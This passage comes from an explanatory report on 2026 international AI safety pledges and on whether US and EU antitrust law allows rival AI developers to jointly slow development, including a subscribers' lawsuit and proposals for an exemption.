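A Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian government statement, gives the full list of signatories. The six countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups also signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, but A Haber's list includes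 neither Japan nor Britain, whose prime minister took part in the meeting.

BetaKit notes that the governments of the United States and China did not sign the Paris call, and neither did Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in both the Paris call and the White House accord. The Paris call includes more countries and more kinds of organisation than the accord, but fewer of the frontier companies.

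Its commitments are broader than the accord's. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes them, based on a French government communiqué. Governments, developers and researchers would build a common framework for testing models. The tests would cover help with hacking, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Participants would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings and reports of serious incidents.

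Developers of advanced models promised to tell the public about known risks, let qualified independent experts test their systems, and create ways to interrupt a system that goes wrong. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

The promise to interrupt a faulty system is hard to keep for companies that publish model weights. Mistral can switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't reach the copies that other people have downloaded. Unless the signatories work out what the promise means for such models, it will constrain closed developers more than open ones.

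The public repository would be the best way to check the call, since anyone could see which companies had contributed and compare their results. Its usefulness would depend largely on who decides which results are too sensitive to publish. If each developer decides for itself, it could easily withhold embarrassing results by calling them sensitive.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué contains no sanctions for signatories that break their promises and no timetable. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. Governments may also not be neutral judges of their fellow signatories. Around the time it signed, for example, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

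### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III first brought AI executives together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran further confidential discussions, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The King launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them.

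Some of the principles are very broad, such as that AI should serve people and the environment. Others are more concrete, such as that people must actually make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. The principles also call for international agreement on "red lines" for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems.

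Freedom Bunker, a news aggregator, reports that no company has formally signed the principles, which include no enforcement or reporting. Royal sources took the companies' help with drafting and their presence at the launch as a sign of support, but this is weak evidence of commitment, because a company can attend a reception and later say that it never agreed to a particular line. The concrete rule about human decisions applies mainly to armies, courts and hospitals that use AI, so a developer could follow it without changing how it trains a model.

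| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Trump and leaders of six companies | Six governments, ten companies, four civil-society groups | No company formally |
| What outsiders can check | Whether roadmaps appear by 31 December | Whether test results reach a public repository, once one exists | Very little |
| What follows a breach | No set penalty | No announced penalty | Nothing |

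Hassabis praised the initiative for going "beyond regulation" to questions about values. It could also lead to a firmer agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to ratify a global AI agreement at their November 2027 summit, when Britain will hold the presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries most obviously missing from the Paris call. The National reports that Burnham planned to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December.

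### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

By early December, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had slowed some of their work, but neither described this as part of an agreement. OpenAI paused some work in September, and Anthropic announced a delay to different work about two months later, on 30 November. The companies gave different reasons, and neither made its delay depend on the other's.

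Altman's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September is weak evidence of an agreement. He said that OpenAI would slow down, which is a promise about one company, and separately called for common standards. Musk's and Hassabis's support for Amodei's essay is even weaker evidence, since a person can favour a joint slowdown while waiting for everyone else to begin.

A pacing agreement would need terms that none of the public commitments of 2026 contain. To delay by three months, for example, Alder and Birch would have to agree on a common start date, a definition of the work they had to stop, and a way for each to confirm that the other had stopped. They would also need to decide what happens if a third developer releases a better model in the second month. The White House accord comes closest to having a timetable, but its dates are for audits and internal controls, and a company could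 meet all of them while training its next model as fast as it can.

The companies could still have reached an unpublished private understanding, and a lawsuit alleges that developers did agree to slow down. The known delays don't show whether the companies agreed to this, because each had its own reasons to wait, and independent delays can look much like coordinated ones from outside.

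## What antitrust law allows rival developers to agree

Two developers that each decide alone to delay a model break no antitrust law, even if the delays look identical from outside. If they agree to delay, they may owe damages to the customers who had to wait. A court therefore has to decide whether they agreed before it can decide whether the agreement was legal.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

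Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects or the companies' reasons. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output among these agreements. Companies that fix a price can't defend themselves by proving it was fair.

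Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). First, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies have to show that the agreement also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

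Which test a court applies often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found that about 97% of the American rule-of-reason cases he reviewed from 1999 to 2009 ended because the plaintiff couldn't show harm to competition.

Safety is hard to use as a defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Developers would therefore have a stronger defence if they argued that an agreement makes customers more willing to buy AI, rather than that it saves lives.

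Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for six months, their losses would be $60 million and the damages $180 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the full amount.

### When public statements become an agreement

Under antitrust law, companies can form an agreement without a contract or even a conversation. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent a letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each copy named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. Each also knew that the plan would work only if they all cooperated. The distributors largely did what he asked, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without direct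 evidence that they had discussed it.

Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint alleging an agreement between companies must include facts that suggest they agreed, not only similar behaviour that each might have chosen independently. One such fact is that a company acted in a way that would have hurt it unless its competitors did the same.

A court may suspect an agreement when developers slow down at the same time and each loses profit by doing so. Alder and Birch could face this suspicion if both delayed in the original example, because delaying costs Alder 2 units of profit whatever Birch does. A court is less likely to suspect a developer that has its own reason to wait, such as a recent security failure. OpenAI's statement that its pause was costly may have impressed the public, but a plaintiff could also quote it as evidence that the pause was against OpenAI's interest.

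Companies can spend years defending an antitrust case based on their public statements, even if they win, as happened in a lawsuit over airline baggage fees. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow a competitor than lead. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and a judge let the case go ahead in 2010. The airlines won in 2017, mainly because the evidence was consistent with each having its own reasons for charging.

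A public invitation to collude can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can challenge such invitations under the FTC Act. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only major competitor how they could end a price war. A developer that announces "we will wait if you do" in an essay about AI safety is also making an offer to its competitors, though for a very different purpose.

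### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. The European Commission, which used Article 101 against the German carmakers, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

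An agreement is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The European exemption may leave more room for safety than American law does. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to society can count if the people who receive them largely overlap with the product's customers. An AI accident could hurt customers along with everyone else, so developers might meet this condition. They would still struggle to prove that a joint delay was indispensable if each could have made its own model safe.

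### Five arrangements, from safest to riskiest

The table ranks five kinds of cooperation by legal risk in the United States. For each kind, the right-hand column gives a change that would make it riskier.

| Arrangement | Likely test | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability report | Rule of reason | Including the sender's planned release date |
| Joint safety research | Rule of reason | Forbidding members to do their own research |
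| Common test method | Rule of reason | Getting customers or suppliers to reject untested models |
| Common release threshold | Disputed, probably rule of reason | Punishing members that release early |
| Pacing agreement | Possibly illegal per se | Delaying without a link to a specific danger |

If Alder tells its rival Birch about a jailbreak, a court would ask what else the message contained and whether the companies agreed on how to respond. Birch can use a description of the flaw to protect its model. It doesn't need to know that Alder's next launch will slip to March, and it could use that date to work out how long it has to win Alder's customers.

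In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts certain exchanges from antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the act might cover some sharing between AI developers but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. A jailbreak that exposes customers' data fits the act's language fairly well, but a discovery that a model can help design a biological virus fits it much less well. Congress let the act lapse in September 2025 before reviving it temporarily, so developers can't assume that its protection will last.

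Another statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, supports joint safety research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Members that notify the government within 90 days of signing also owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit.

The limit on damages could change a company's decision about whether to join a research project. Suppose the project is worth $20 million to the company, but the company sees a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over $100 million of harm. It would stay out if it faced triple damages, which have an expected cost of $30 million, but join if it faced only actual damages, which have an expected cost of $10 million.

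A court would ask whether the companies were really doing research together and whether any restrictions on members were necessary for it. Forbidding a member to run its own safety research would usually be hard to justify. Access to unreleased models also makes cooperation legally riskier, because it reveals future products to a competitor. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models on each other in 2025, though a wish to protect trade secrets could explain it equally well.

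The danger of a common test method is that companies will use it to exclude a competitor. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner using tests that weren't objective, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. A court reviewing an AI test would ask whether it measures a real danger, whether smaller developers can use it on fair terms, and what happens to a model that fails. A test is much safer legally if each customer and developer decides for itself what to do with the results.

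A common release threshold limits what companies can sell. Suppose Alder and Birch agree not to release any model that can break into a company's network until its safeguards block 99% of attempts. A court would ask how they chose 99%, whether a limited release would be safe enough, and whether either company could change its mind. The companies could argue that buyers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a reliable minimum makes people more willing to buy. Unlike the engineers' argument about dangerous buildings, this argument identifies a benefit to competition. A plaintiff would reply that the companies had taken away a product some customers wanted.

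In his essay, Amodei suggests checkpoints that could also stop further development, as Holland & Knight explains. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a given success rate, its developer would need certain safety certifications before continuing. Such a checkpoint is more restrictive than a release threshold, but it is tied to a specific danger, and each company could continue as soon as it met the conditions.

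A pacing agreement is the riskiest because it looks most like an agreement to restrict output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. An agreement to limit computing power, the type of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI would reduce or delay what customers could buy.

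A court would mainly ask whether the agreement had any purpose besides reducing competition. Alder and Birch each earn 3 units more by delaying together than by both shipping, entirely because they avoid accidents. But members of a price-fixing cartel also earn more by agreeing to hold back, and the reason for the extra profit is harder for a court to see than for a reader of the example.

Developers can reasonably argue that their agreement should not be condemned automatically, because the Supreme Court has warned judges not to apply the per se rule to practices they have little experience with. Even if they win that argument, a court might still find the agreement illegal. In *NCAA*, the Court applied the rule of reason because sports leagues cannot exist without some common rules, but it still found the colleges' limits on televised football games illegal.

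Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a naked restraint. The firm contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it doesn't solve the problem that leads developers to seek a pacing agreement, because each could still speed up when it saw a competitor waiting.

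### Why formal standards bodies have more protection

Antitrust law still applies to agreements that competitors make in a formal standards body. Courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason because common standards can help competition, for example by letting customers mix products from different companies. A fair procedure also makes it harder for one group to use the standard against another.

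The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the protections for joint research to formal standards work. Its definition of a standards development organisation requires openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. In practice, people affected by a standard must be able to take part, no single interest should dominate, and the body must consider objections properly. Courts apply the rule of reason to the standards work of a body that meets this definition. If the body has notified the government, it owes only actual damages when it loses an antitrust case.

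This protection doesn't cover agreements to fix prices or divide markets. It also protects the organisation more than the companies inside it, because a company that takes part and stands to benefit directly can still owe triple damages. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google founded their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and dominated its decisions, the body probably wouldn't meet the definition, and even if it did, the three founders would get little protection.

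Two Supreme Court cases show how companies can abuse a respected standards body. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved the society's safety codes for boilers. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, and Hydrolevel sold a competing version with a time delay.

An executive at McDonnell & Miller, a rival of Hydrolevel, sat on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' subcommittee for the relevant code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society about time delays, and the chairman drafted the reply. The reply, sent on the society's letterhead, implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it gained nothing, because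 the men had acted with its apparent authority.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical code that many American governments wrote into law. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether the code should allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Companies that made steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their membership and travel. Many of the recruits knew nothing about the subject and followed instructions from group leaders, who used walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

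Allied Tube hadn't broken the association's rules, but a jury awarded the plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million in damages, which were then tripled. Allied Tube argued that it was trying to influence governments, which competitors may legally do together. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Allied Tube had worked through a private body whose members had their own commercial interests.

A similar abuse in AI could involve a developer helping to write an official interpretation that makes a rival's safeguards look inadequate. This would be much harder to spot than a block vote, because few outsiders could tell whether the interpretation was technically reasonable. Clear rules on conflicts of interest and a second group to check interpretations would reduce the risk.

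### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, their main claim is that the companies illegally restrained competition through a public agreement.

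The plaintiffs say the companies reached this agreement largely on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three publicly supported the essay. They argue that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown* reports the complaint's argument that rival companies can't lawfully settle between them that competing has become "too dangerous".

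The plaintiffs also claim that the coordination began earlier. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility.

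The strongest evidence for the plaintiffs is that competitors' leaders supported the same proposal on the same day, each knowing that the others could see it. This resembles the film distributors' case, except that the distributors then acted on specific terms. Amodei asked in his essay for government help with some kinds of coordination, which suggests that he didn't think a deal already existed. Altman's most specific promise was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI can sell. The July statement called for government action, so the companies could argue that it was ordinary lobbying.

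The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement caused a slowdown and that they lost something as a result. Anthropic's delay in November came more than ten weeks after the lawsuit began, and the company didn't describe it as part of an agreement. Even if the plaintiffs prove that a model arrived late, they would still have to estimate how much a better model would have been worth to a monthly subscriber.

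None of the companies immediately commented on the lawsuit, and no detailed public answer to its main claim is known. SpaceXAI's reported response has been procedural, an attempt to separate itself from the case and send its part to arbitration. The subscribers opposed that attempt in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. The ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

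### Missing federal guidelines

Developers have had less official advice since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The 2000 guidelines explained how the agencies analysed joint projects and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. One zone applied to companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research projects if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work.

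A joint research project between OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified for the research zone, because Google, Meta and xAI could have counted as the three rivals. Adding Google would have made it harder to qualify. The zones never covered agreements that were illegal per se, so companies considering a pacing agreement would have found little reassurance in them.

The agencies said the guidelines no longer gave reliable advice about modern markets. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies published no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*.

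On 23 February 2026, the DOJ and FTC began a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They asked which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies it should cover, and gave data sharing as an example. The FTC accepted comments until 24 April. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* notes that the agencies had no draft guidelines when the inquiry began.

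In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance specific to AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, referred to the 2014 statement on cyber threats and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. In mid-November, antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still discussing guidance as something the agencies should provide. The 2000 guidelines have no known replacement.

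### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", as Huamani reports. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver.

Both positions can be right, because they may concern different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI can share vulnerabilities or compare test methods under existing law. A joint limit on training is far harder to defend, and Amodei wanted government support for that kind of coordination. By October, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger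 request than a waiver for conversations.

Ferguson objected that companies were seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Opposition to an exemption crosses party lines. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Joe Biden, said existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety and security didn't require an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

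These critics are persuasive on ordinary safety work, but they say little about useful agreements that current law might forbid. Developers may also avoid lawful projects because they can't be sure a court would uphold them. Four remedies could reduce that uncertainty to different degrees.

| Remedy | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Shows what federal enforcers are likely to challenge | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
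| Business review letter | States the Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Takes work to obtain and doesn't bind private plaintiffs |
| Wider safe harbour for joint ventures | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages | Needs Congress, and companies could still lose |
| Full exemption | Blocks antitrust claims over the conduct it covers | Could protect a cartel |

Guidance is the easiest remedy to update as the technology changes. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's informal survey opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would still be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, who remained anonymous, so the survey doesn't represent the whole profession. One expert worried that letting agencies weigh safety against competition would invite them to consider many other social goals too.

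Guidance can't stop people like the subscribers from suing. A court may find guidance persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. A business review letter has the same weakness, but it gives developers a more specific answer and could come quickly if officials made it a priority. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer requests about public-health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

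Felstead proposes changing the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which currently does not cover agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions with a demonstrated link to reducing a risk, under a transparent process with time limits and regular review. This could cover a pause after developers found a specific dangerous ability. An open-ended pause to let safety research catch up would be harder to cover, because nobody could say when the danger had passed.

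In 1998, when companies were worried that computers would fail as their clocks reached the year 2000, Congress gave them a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing information and fixing the problem together. The exemption, which ended in July 2001, did not cover fixing prices or output, dividing markets or organising boycotts. A similar law could protect most AI safety work without protecting an agreement on the pace of development.

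The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims, including those brought by private plaintiffs. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The act could provide the kind of government supervision that Amodei requested, if officials were willing to treat slower AI development as a national defence measure.

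The objection that an exemption would shelter a cartel is strongest if developers decide for themselves when a danger justifies a delay. They could stop releasing better models, keep charging for old ones and claim they were doing so for safety. Public criteria for a delay, an independent judge of the evidence and an automatic end date would make such abuse harder. But the judge would need to understand unreleased models, and the people best able to do that often work for the companies making the agreement.

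Congress could remove the need for a private agreement by requiring every developer to meet the same conditions before training or releasing a powerful model. A developer that waited because the law required it wouldn't be joining a conspiracy. Developers may legally lobby together for such a law even if it would hurt their competitors, so the law wouldn't resolve Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry.
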